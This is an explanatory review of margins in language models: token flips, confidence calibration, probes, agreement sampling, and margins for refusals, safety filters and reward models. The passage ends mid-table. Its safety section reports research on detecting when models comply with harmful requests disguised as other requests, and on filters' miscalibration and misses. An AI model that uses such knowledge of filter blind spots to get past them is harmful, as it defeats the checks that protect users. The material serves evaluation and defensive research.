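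The way these models choose positions concentrates the flips in a minority of tokens. The models normally write a token only if its confidence is at least 0.9, but when no position qualifies, they write the most confident one anyway. These forced choices made up 16.5% of LLaDA's tokens but 97.1% of the token flips that remained in its finished answers. For Dream, they made up 29.2% of tokens and 88.8% of the remaining flips.

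### Fine-tuning for larger token margins

A developer can try to prevent flips by training the model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty of max(0, m − margin) to the usual training loss, where the margin is the top token's lead over the runner-up, whether or not the top token is correct. They took the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance and set m to twice that value, to allow for the top logit falling by that value and the runner-up rising by the same amount.

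They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems. The first three rows of the table compare answers generated alone with answers generated in a batch of 32.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested for changes | 256 | 256 |
| Flipped tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that changed | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers (1,319 problems) | 35.9% | 33.1% |
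| Median margin where flips occurred | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5th percentile of all margins | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 95th percentile of all margins | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The penalty prevented about a third of the flips but lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. It reduced the number of small margins, but the hardware disturbance stayed the same, so the remaining near-ties were as fragile as before. But on programming problems, slightly more outputs changed than with ordinary fine-tuning. All the models trained this way had at most half a billion parameters, and the penalty worked poorly on some of them.

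### From one flip to a different answer

A low flip rate per token can still affect many answers. The 197 flips in the table average 0.77 per answer. If they were distributed randomly, about 54% of answers (1 − exp(−0.77)) would contain at least one, which almost exactly matches the observed share. After a flip, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens can change even if their original margins were large. In the TinyLlama test, the outputs that changed differed in length by an average of 34 tokens.

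Xu and colleagues give an example in which a near-tie changed the result of a calculation. Both versions of a model had written "Number of children = 23786 - 8417 - 9092". The uncompressed model then left a blank line, did the two subtractions one after the other, and got the correct answer, 6277. The compressed model had a near-tie between starting the next line with "Number" and placing an equals sign three positions later. It placed the equals sign, which committed it to doing the calculation in a single equation. It got the intermediate sum wrong and answered 7277.

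Many individual flips did no harm, but the risk of a wrong answer grew with the number of flips. Among problems that the uncompressed models solved, the compressed versions failed on 0% to 4% when no forced choice had flipped a token and on 28% to 29% when at least five had. To test whether these choices caused the errors, Xu and colleagues replaced them with the uncompressed model's choices. This corrected 30 of 33 broken answers for LLaDA. For Dream, they also replaced the first choice in each block of text, and together the replacements corrected 32 of 36.

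A token can also change without altering the meaning. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *MARS* to speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. They accept a drafted token that is the large model's second choice, such as "lovely" instead of "nice", if its logit is more than 90% of the top one. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this raised the average speed-up over ordinary decoding from 3.12 to 3.74 times, and they report almost no loss of quality across their tests. But the rule also accepts tokens that are not nearly tied. Logits of 20 and 18.5 satisfy it, although the first token is about 4.5 times as probable.

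Changed tokens affect correctness more on some tasks than on others. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26.2% of the outputs were identical, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test result. On school maths problems, 19% of the model's answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy barely changed, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16.

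The flip rate does not determine the change in accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced nearly the same flip rate on maths problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Rewording, translation and new formats

A change of wording can disturb the logits far more than rounding does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the format of a prompt, such as its spacing or capitalization, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, so the share of answers that changed was larger than the drop in accuracy.

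Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on the models' internal representations. They put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the representations of two such prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The change in a token's log probability is approximately bounded by this distance times the model's local sensitivity, so a large distance permits a large change. Making the two representations match at one layer reduced the differences in output, which supports the explanation. In the models they tested, all with at most 4 billion parameters, the template usually affected the logits more than the question did.

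The flip-rate formula is unreliable for disturbances like these. With ρ(0) = 0.2 and σ = 2, it gives 23%, but this assumes that margins of 4 or 5 are as common as near-ties. Rewording may also favour a particular answer. If a new format raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no", a "no" with a margin of 1.5 will flip but a "yes" with a margin of 0.1 will not. Ranking the two by margin would wrongly predict that the "yes" is more likely to flip.

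Margins can still be useful if rewordings do not all push in the same direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, using yes/no questions about chest X-rays, with about five rewordings of each question in the larger test set. They ranked answers by entropy, which is equivalent to ranking by margin when there are two possible answers. The model was a version of MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, fine-tuned to answer more consistently.

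Answers with smaller margins were more likely to change under at least one rewording. Margins predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.821 on 196 questions from the hospital data used in training and 0.823 on 861 questions from another source. Some rewordings, such as changing "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?", can reverse the correct answer, but excluding them made almost no difference. When the model abstained on the 20% of questions with the smallest margins, the share of answers that changed fell from about 12% to 5.7%.

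These results show that a margin can predict sensitivity to rewording on data from a new source, but they cover one task and one change of source. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of MedGemma's answers on the second dataset that changed under rewording, from 74% to 13%. A high AUROC can be misleading. Another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, reached 0.95 before fine-tuning, largely because it answered "yes" to nearly 90% of the questions and so rarely changed its answer.

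*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier finding that general language models' confidence correlates with their stability across prompts. The evidence on translation is less direct. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording multiple-choice questions changed models' answers in both English and Spanish, sometimes even when the wordings were almost identical. The effect on accuracy depended on how well the original phrasing matched the training data, not on the language. The paper did not test whether margins could predict these changes.

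An operator who knows which rewordings or formats to expect can measure how far they move the margin on a sample of questions, much as Kalita and Singh did with six changes to images. If these changes often move the margin by 3, a margin of 1 is weak evidence that the output will stay the same under them, even though a change in batching would almost certainly not alter it. The measurement may not apply to a new language or format, so the operator would need to repeat it there.

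## Do token margins predict whether a language model's answer is right?

Token margins help predict whether a language model's answer is right, but they are much better at predicting whether its output will change. Comparing several answers to the same question usually separates right from wrong more accurately, but it takes much more computation.

### Why a token margin is not the chance of being right

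A token margin compares two possible next pieces of text, while correctness depends on what the whole answer means. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Hamlet*. The model gives the first token "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.46 and "William" 0.44, and after "William" it almost always continues with "Shakespeare". The other 0.10 goes to wrong names. The probability of a correct answer is about 0.90, but the confidence gap is only 0.02 and the logit margin is ln(0.46/0.44), or about 0.04.

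The same model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.70 and "Canberra" 0.20 when asked for the capital of Australia. Its answer would be "Sydney", which is wrong, with a margin of ln(3.5), or about 1.25. An operator who reviewed the smallest margins first would check the correct answer and miss the wrong one.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the answer. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning would solve this, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth as one of three obstacles, along with equivalent wordings and the way preference training and decoding settings distort token probabilities.

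Scoring a longer answer also requires combining the scores of its tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so 20 tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. The geometric mean removes this penalty for length but can hide a single low-probability token. If a model gives the key digit of a date a probability of 0.30 and each of 19 other tokens 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

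In a long solution, a model may make its mistake well before the final answer. If it writes that 16 × 5 is 90, it may then give "90" nearly all the probability as its final answer, because that follows from the text so far. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into a form of this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Their models often named an answer while reasoning, which biased the probability they later gave it.

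A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested four small models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions. It scored each multiple-choice option by its average log probability per token and converted the scores into a confidence. This confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61.

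### Choosing between lines of reasoning

The best-known positive result dates from 2024, when many models still answered maths questions without showing any working unless the prompt asked for it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used the confidence gap to find better answers:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens and continue each one with greedy decoding.
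2. Find the final answer in each of the ten texts, for example by taking the last number.
3. Average the confidence gap over the tokens of that answer, and choose the text with the largest average.

One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The greedy output of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was "$60.00", with a gap of 0.029. Another of the ten texts showed the calculation and gave the correct answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994.

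On 100 school maths problems, this method raised accuracy from 44% to 72%. Choosing the text with the highest average log probability gave only 51%. Wang and Zhou read the chosen texts and found step-by-step working in 88% of them. The gap therefore helped mainly by identifying texts in which the model had worked the problem out. Reasoning models now write out their working by default, so a score has to distinguish good working from bad, which is harder.

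*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the gap between the top two token probabilities as a training signal. It justifies this choice with an example in which the top token has probability 0.60 and the runner-up 0.55, but these add up to more than 1. The gap can differ sharply from the top probability only when the top probability is fairly low. If the top probability is 0.95, the runner-up can have at most 0.05, so the gap must be between 0.90 and 0.95.

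*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores whole reasoning texts by the model's confidence in their tokens. Its method, DeepConf, scores each token by the negative average log probability of the model's top candidates. With two candidates, the score is 0.69 for a tie and 2.3 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so it rises with the margin. One version averages the score over the last 2,048 tokens of each text, keeps the most confident 10% of the texts and takes a weighted vote among their answers. The table gives this version's accuracy, in percent, on problems from two maths competitions.

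| Model and competition | Single text | Vote among 512 texts | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Another version stops generating a text as soon as its confidence falls too low, which cut token use by up to 84.7%. But filtering lowered accuracy in the last two rows. A vote among few texts is risky when the model confidently gives the same wrong answer in many of them.

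Some of DeepConf's success may come from favouring shorter texts. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, generated 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each solution's score was its lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens, the measure DeepConf uses to stop texts early. The table gives the AUROC for ranking right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.

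| Score | Competition problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest solution first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Confidence drifts slowly up and down over a text, so a longer text has more chances to reach a low point. As individual solutions to the competition problems grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest average confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

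This test used one small model, and only 127 of the problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. It does not refute the gains with larger models, but those gains were measured mainly against plain voting. A vote among the shortest texts would be a more informative comparison. A trained verifier may also do better than raw confidence. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plots scores for three competition problems. The DeepConf scores for right and wrong solutions overlap heavily, while a verifier's scores are more clearly separated.

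### Calibration after preference training

Developers usually train language models on human preferences between answers, which often makes the models overconfident. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters after such training. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions by applying softmax to the logits of the answer letters.

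The researchers compared temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, with their method, CALM. CALM continues training the model on correct answers while adjusting a scale and an offset for each token, so that the model spreads its probability more widely on held-out inputs. For the results in the table, they fitted both methods on general instructions and tested them on the multiple-choice questions.

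| Model | Calibration error, original | With temperature scaling | With CALM | Accuracy, original | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for two of the four models. CALM improved calibration for all four, but Mistral lost eight percentage points of accuracy, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between runs. When Jin and colleagues could use labelled questions of the same kind as the test, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to between 0.022 and 0.059 and beat CALM on every model.

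They also tested free-text answers by training on one set of trivia questions and testing on another. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask a model for the probability that its answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this stated confidence is not interchangeable with token probabilities, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

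Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 widely used models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 86% confidence and 36% accuracy on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but 79% confidence and 93% accuracy on reading comprehension. A shift towards harder questions can therefore cause severe overconfidence, because accuracy falls much more than stated confidence does.

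To control difficulty more precisely, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability, from official life tables, was 10%. For 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues could also compare stated confidence with token probabilities. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers measured an answer's probability after the model had reasoned its way to that answer.

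Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, even on subjects the training didn't cover. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on maths problems to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first statement is the share of the model's repeated attempts at the problem that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows how accurate the second statement was on tasks outside maths, compared with the same models before this training.

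| Model and test | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, graduate-level science | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, obscure facts | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, graduate-level science | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B, trivia | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
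| 30B, obscure facts | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

On science questions, the 7B model's confidence came much closer to its average accuracy, but was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On obscure facts, where both models were right only about 5% of the time, calibration errors remained large. Swapping the two training targets gave worse calibration in all six of these tests. Rewarding only correct answers also hurt calibration, raising the 7B model's error on science questions from 0.419 to 0.609.

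### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree avoids two of the problems with token margins. "Shakespeare" and "William Shakespeare" count as the same answer, and a slip in one attempt may not occur in the next. Sampling does not help when the model has learned something false, because a model that assigns nearly all its probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia will repeat the mistake.

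Agreement is costly to measure, so Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, developed a way to predict it from a single answer:

1. Generate at least two answers to each of several hundred questions and record whether they match. The questions need no labels.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict a match from the model's internal activations at the last token of the first answer.
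3. On separate questions, compare the classifier's scores with the actual rate of agreement, and correct them. If 200 questions have scores near 0.8 but the answers match on only 120 of them, the corrected confidence is 0.60.

A single pair of answers is a very noisy measure of one question, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores. After this preparation, when the model is used, it has to generate only one answer per question.

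The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on maths and general questions. They then used maths problems in eight languages, calibrating on some languages and testing on others. They did the same across different sets of maths problems and across different sets of general questions. In the table, the token probability is the geometric mean over the whole response, including the reasoning. The first two columns of results come from tests without a shift between calibration and test data, and the last three give calibration error under each kind of shift.

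| Score | Answers generated | AUROC | Calibration error | New languages | New maths problems | New general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.655 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.635 | 0.268 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Predicted agreement | 1 | 0.685 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Measured agreement | about 100 | 0.836 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

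Measured agreement ranked answers best by a wide margin. Predicted agreement had a similar calibration error without a shift, and its error under language shift was 0.08, compared with about 0.14 for token probabilities. However, its AUROC was only slightly higher than theirs. The columns cover different mixtures of tasks, so they don't show how much a shift damaged each score. Only predicted agreement was fitted to the old data, so the other three scores don't depend on the calibration set.

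Fitting token probabilities directly to agreement worked well without a distribution shift, with an error of 0.069. On new maths problems, the error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for unadjusted token probabilities. The relation between token probability and agreement had evidently changed between the two sets of problems.

Zollo and colleagues also tried using only the tokens of the final answer. With no distribution shift, this raised the calibration error from 0.197 to 0.296. One would expect this if a model becomes nearly certain of its answer by the end of its reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

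Agreement is less useful when a model gets nearly all the questions wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares confidence signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and 50 competition maths problems. On the science questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence. With so few questions, that difference is too small to be meaningful. On the maths problems, where the model was rarely right, every signal predicted correctness only weakly.

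Combining signals does not remove the effect of a shift either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that averages the stated confidence of the answers in the largest group of matching answers. Calibration training reduced the score's error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar tasks and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones, where it was still almost twice as large.

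### Self-checks and internal activations

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The confidence then comes from the logit margin between "True" and "False". This avoids the problem of equivalent wordings, because the margin concerns a judgement about the answer instead of its phrasing. It requires running the model once more to produce a single token.

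Phalod found that the self-check predicted correctness much better than average log probability in some cases and worse in others. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the self-check raised the AUROC on difficult science questions from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. For TinyLlama, it fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so the model tended to endorse its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell from 0.614 to 0.494. A developer would need labelled examples from the task to know whether the self-check is worth using.

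A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. It adds almost no computation to each answer, but the operator needs access to the activations and, usually, labelled examples to train it on. Like any classifier, a probe can rely on shortcuts. For example, if long answers are more often wrong in the training data, the probe may detect length instead of error.

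In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so the length or style of an answer could not reveal the correct label. For three models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, they trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary probes, then of these balanced ones.

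| Model | Familiar trivia | New question set | Questions on obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.769 / 0.759 | 0.654 / 0.745 | 0.541 / 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 / 0.687 | 0.694 / 0.710 | 0.642 / 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.615 / 0.732 | 0.607 / 0.678 | 0.585 / 0.573 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six tests on new questions, even though two of them had done worse on familiar ones. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the balanced labels may not explain the whole difference. Even the better probes had an AUROC of at most 0.745 after the shift, so they still failed to separate many wrong answers from correct ones.

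Probes can predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on activations from the end of the question, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After training on trivia, the probes predicted success on several unfamiliar sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did.

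Probes can also be better calibrated than stated confidence. In a test of a forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe and stated confidence had nearly identical AUROCs of about 0.76 on familiar data, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The probe remained better calibrated on questions from two new sources, but its error rose to 0.064 and 0.140, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence.

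### Access to token probabilities

Operators can monitor token margins only if they run the model themselves or its provider returns token probabilities. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models but could use token probabilities from only three. Two were Llama models that they ran themselves. The third was GPT-4o, for which OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable tokens at each step. They could not get token probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and those from DeepSeek were unusable.

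The top five tokens are enough to calculate a token margin, but some related scores need more. Mallappa used the top 20 to calculate DeepConf's score. If an answer option falls outside the top five, it is missing from the results, and Michael and colleagues had to treat its probability as zero. Access can differ even between models from one company, so operators need to check the interface of the exact model they use.

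Stated confidence and agreement need only the text of the answers. Predicted agreement can also work without access to the model's internals. Zollo and colleagues tested this by passing each question and answer through a separate open model with 4 billion parameters and using that model's activations. Without a distribution shift, the calibration error was 0.083 and the AUROC 0.705, almost the same as with the original model's activations.

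## Can margins serve as a safety signal for refusals, filters and reward models?

Margins can help developers choose which safety decisions a person should check, but a large margin is weak evidence that a decision is safe. Developers use margins for decisions about whether a language model will refuse a request, whether a filter will label a text as harmful, and which of two answers a reward model will prefer. Each kind of decision has its own margin, which can be large even when the decision is wrong.

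### Refusing and complying words

The token margin has the same weakness for refusals as for factual answers, because a language model can word a refusal in many ways. A near-tie between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" does not mean that the model might comply. Researchers therefore take the average logit of words that typically begin a compliant answer and subtract the average for words typical of refusals. If the averages are 3.0 and 5.0, this refusal margin is −2.0, which points towards a refusal.

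Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked this margin as models wrote their responses. They listed 21 complying phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and 26 refusing ones, such as "I can't" and "illegal", and averaged the ten largest logits from each list at each step. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same 60 harmful requests, each disguised in three ways, which produced 720 responses. A separate filter model judged that 39.6% of the responses complied. The table shows how well several scores separated the complying responses from the rest.

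| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| Average margin over the whole response | 0.758 |
| Number of tokens until refusing words lead | 0.784 |
| Check for refusal keywords | 0.748 |

The average margin was barely better than looking for keywords. Park and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.932 for the margin, but this comes from a check with 60 requests on a single Llama model, where entropy alone reached 0.898. Across the 12 combinations of model and disguise, the margin's AUROC ranged from 0.516 to 0.977, and the highest value came from a combination with only three harmful responses.

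Other controls support using the difference between two groups of words. In a comparison covering 11 of the 12 combinations, the full margin had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusing words alone and 0.518 for the complying words alone. The two groups' averages are strongly correlated (0.979), and subtracting one from the other removes the variation they share.

A margin of zero separates harmful responses from the others poorly. The average margin was positive in 92% of the harmful responses, but also in 50% of the others. Flagging every response with a positive average would have flagged 479 responses, of which 263 were harmful. The labels are also uncertain, since two other judge models agreed with the first judge on only 84% and 88% of the responses.

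The study did not test unseen kinds of request, because every combination used the same 60 requests. The margin needs no training, so it could be applied to new topics, but its accuracy there is unknown, and the word lists are in English. A side experiment gives some reason for caution, because the AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.73 when Park and colleagues used word lists derived from the responses to one disguise to judge finished responses to another.

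An operator also needs access to the logits of all the listed words. When only the 20 most probable tokens at each step were available, 2% to 3% of the refusing tokens were visible, and the resulting margin was almost unrelated to the true one.

### Why the first token is not enough

A margin measured at the first token does not reflect later shifts between compliance and refusal. In 40% of the responses that did not comply, complying words scored higher than refusing words before the first token but lower on average afterwards, so a check at the start would have misjudged these responses.

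Another first-token measure shows that clear separation and safe behaviour are different things. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, sorted responses into safe and helpful answers, refusals, and unsafe answers. They then measured how distinct the three groups were in the first-token logits. For each response, a is the average distance to others in its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The separation is the average of

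(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. The table compares it with a safety score out of 100, which gives full marks for a safe and helpful answer and half marks for a refusal.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Separation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.033 | 78.3 |
| Trained on safe answers | −0.026 | 93.0 |
| Trained on safe answers, then on preferences | −0.013 | 97.6 |
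| Trained to switch between three modes | 0.131 | 97.6 |

The last two versions were equally safe but had very different separation, and Si and colleagues state that low separation does not imply poor safety. A model that nearly always answers safely has few unsafe answers to separate from the rest. They measured the last version in all three of its modes, including one that produces unfiltered answers for internal testing, so its higher separation reflects the range of behaviour it can be told to show.

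### Filters on new formats, languages and topics

A safety filter is a classifier that labels a user's request or a model's answer as harmful or harmless. Its margin is the difference between the two labels' logits. Because there are only two labels, the calibration problems described earlier apply directly to this margin.

A filter's calibration can depend heavily on the format of the text. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that a small filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had a calibration error between 0.02 and 0.09 on ordinary requests and answers. The error rose to between 0.40 and 0.49 on records of AI agents' actions and on texts the filter had to judge against a written policy. Every public filter they tested had an error above 0.30 on at least one of these new formats.

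To improve this, they rewrote 1,000 safety cases as requests, answers, conversations and records of one or several agents, and retrained the filter on all versions. One part of the training adjusts the filter's confidence:

1. For each version of a case, take the other versions that have the same correct label.
2. Average the probability that the filter gives the correct label on them. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the target is 0.6.
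3. Penalise confidence that is too far from the target, more heavily when it is too high. A confidence of 0.95 would therefore fall.

The table gives the results on the new formats. The F1 score, out of 100, is high only if the filter finds most of the harmful cases and is usually right when it flags a case as harmful.

| Test | F1, original | F1, retrained | Calibration error, original | Retrained without the confidence penalty | Fully retrained |
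|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent records | 9.8 | 66.4 | 0.492 | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| Policy violations | 4.3 | 64.8 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.100 |
| User-defined policies | 56.7 | 74.9 | 0.395 | 0.254 | 0.059 |

The confidence penalty greatly improved calibration and hardly changed the F1 scores. Temperature scaling, fitted on the same kind of rewritten cases, left larger calibration errors, of 0.12 to 0.22. The results are encouraging for new formats, although the training data already included other kinds of agent records. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the filter is robust to entirely new kinds of harm.

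A filter that ranks texts well can still make many confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often filters are wrong with over 90% confidence on test sets held out from training. Qwen3Guard was among the best at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, but it made such errors more often than a filter based on a diffusion language model.

There is less direct evidence on languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a filter can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never tested its decision boundary there. A model is not necessarily most vulnerable in the languages where it is most uncertain. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied language models' own responses to harmful requests, rather than filters, across 61 model configurations and 10 languages. Responses were more uncertain in languages with little training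 data, yet 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in those languages.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found that filters' performance varied widely between categories of risk, and that filters were generally better at avoiding false alarms than at finding harmful texts. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared four dedicated filters on English test sets. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed some of these items because its policy covers only four types of harm. A wide margin on such an item may mean only that it clearly falls outside the filter's policy.

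### What a reward margin measures

A reward model scores answers, and developers use these scores to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The reward margin is one answer's score minus another's for the same prompt. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the margin into a probability:

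P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A margin of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so one score by itself has no fixed meaning.

This conversion assumes that a single score per answer can explain the preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce all three choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) simulated preferences that fit this assumption and others that did not. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 points when it did not. Training had recovered the best available scores in both cases, so more data could not remove the extra error.

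### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also proved that accuracy on new pairs depends on the true margins between answers and on how well the training comparisons connect the answers that appear in the test. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never compares A or B with C or D. We can't tell from these comparisons whether A or C is better, because raising the scores of both C and D by 5 could reverse the order of A and C without changing the fit to the training data.

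The connectivity λ measures this weakness. For any two reward functions f and g that the model could learn, it compares how differently they judge the training pairs with how differently they score the test answers:

λ = smallest value of (average of (f's margin − g's margin)² on training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test answers).

In the example, λ is zero if the test covers all four answers. The accuracy guarantee then follows in three steps:

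1. A learned margin has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true margin.
2. The average squared error of the margins is at most about C/λ, where C reflects the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with more data.
3. The share of pairs with an error above k is therefore at most about C/(k²λ).

Leaving out a constant, this gives, for any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C/(k²λ).

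If 90% of pairs have margins of at least 1 and C/λ is 0.05, accuracy is at least 85%. Halving the connectivity lowers this guarantee to 80%.

The researchers then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
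| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
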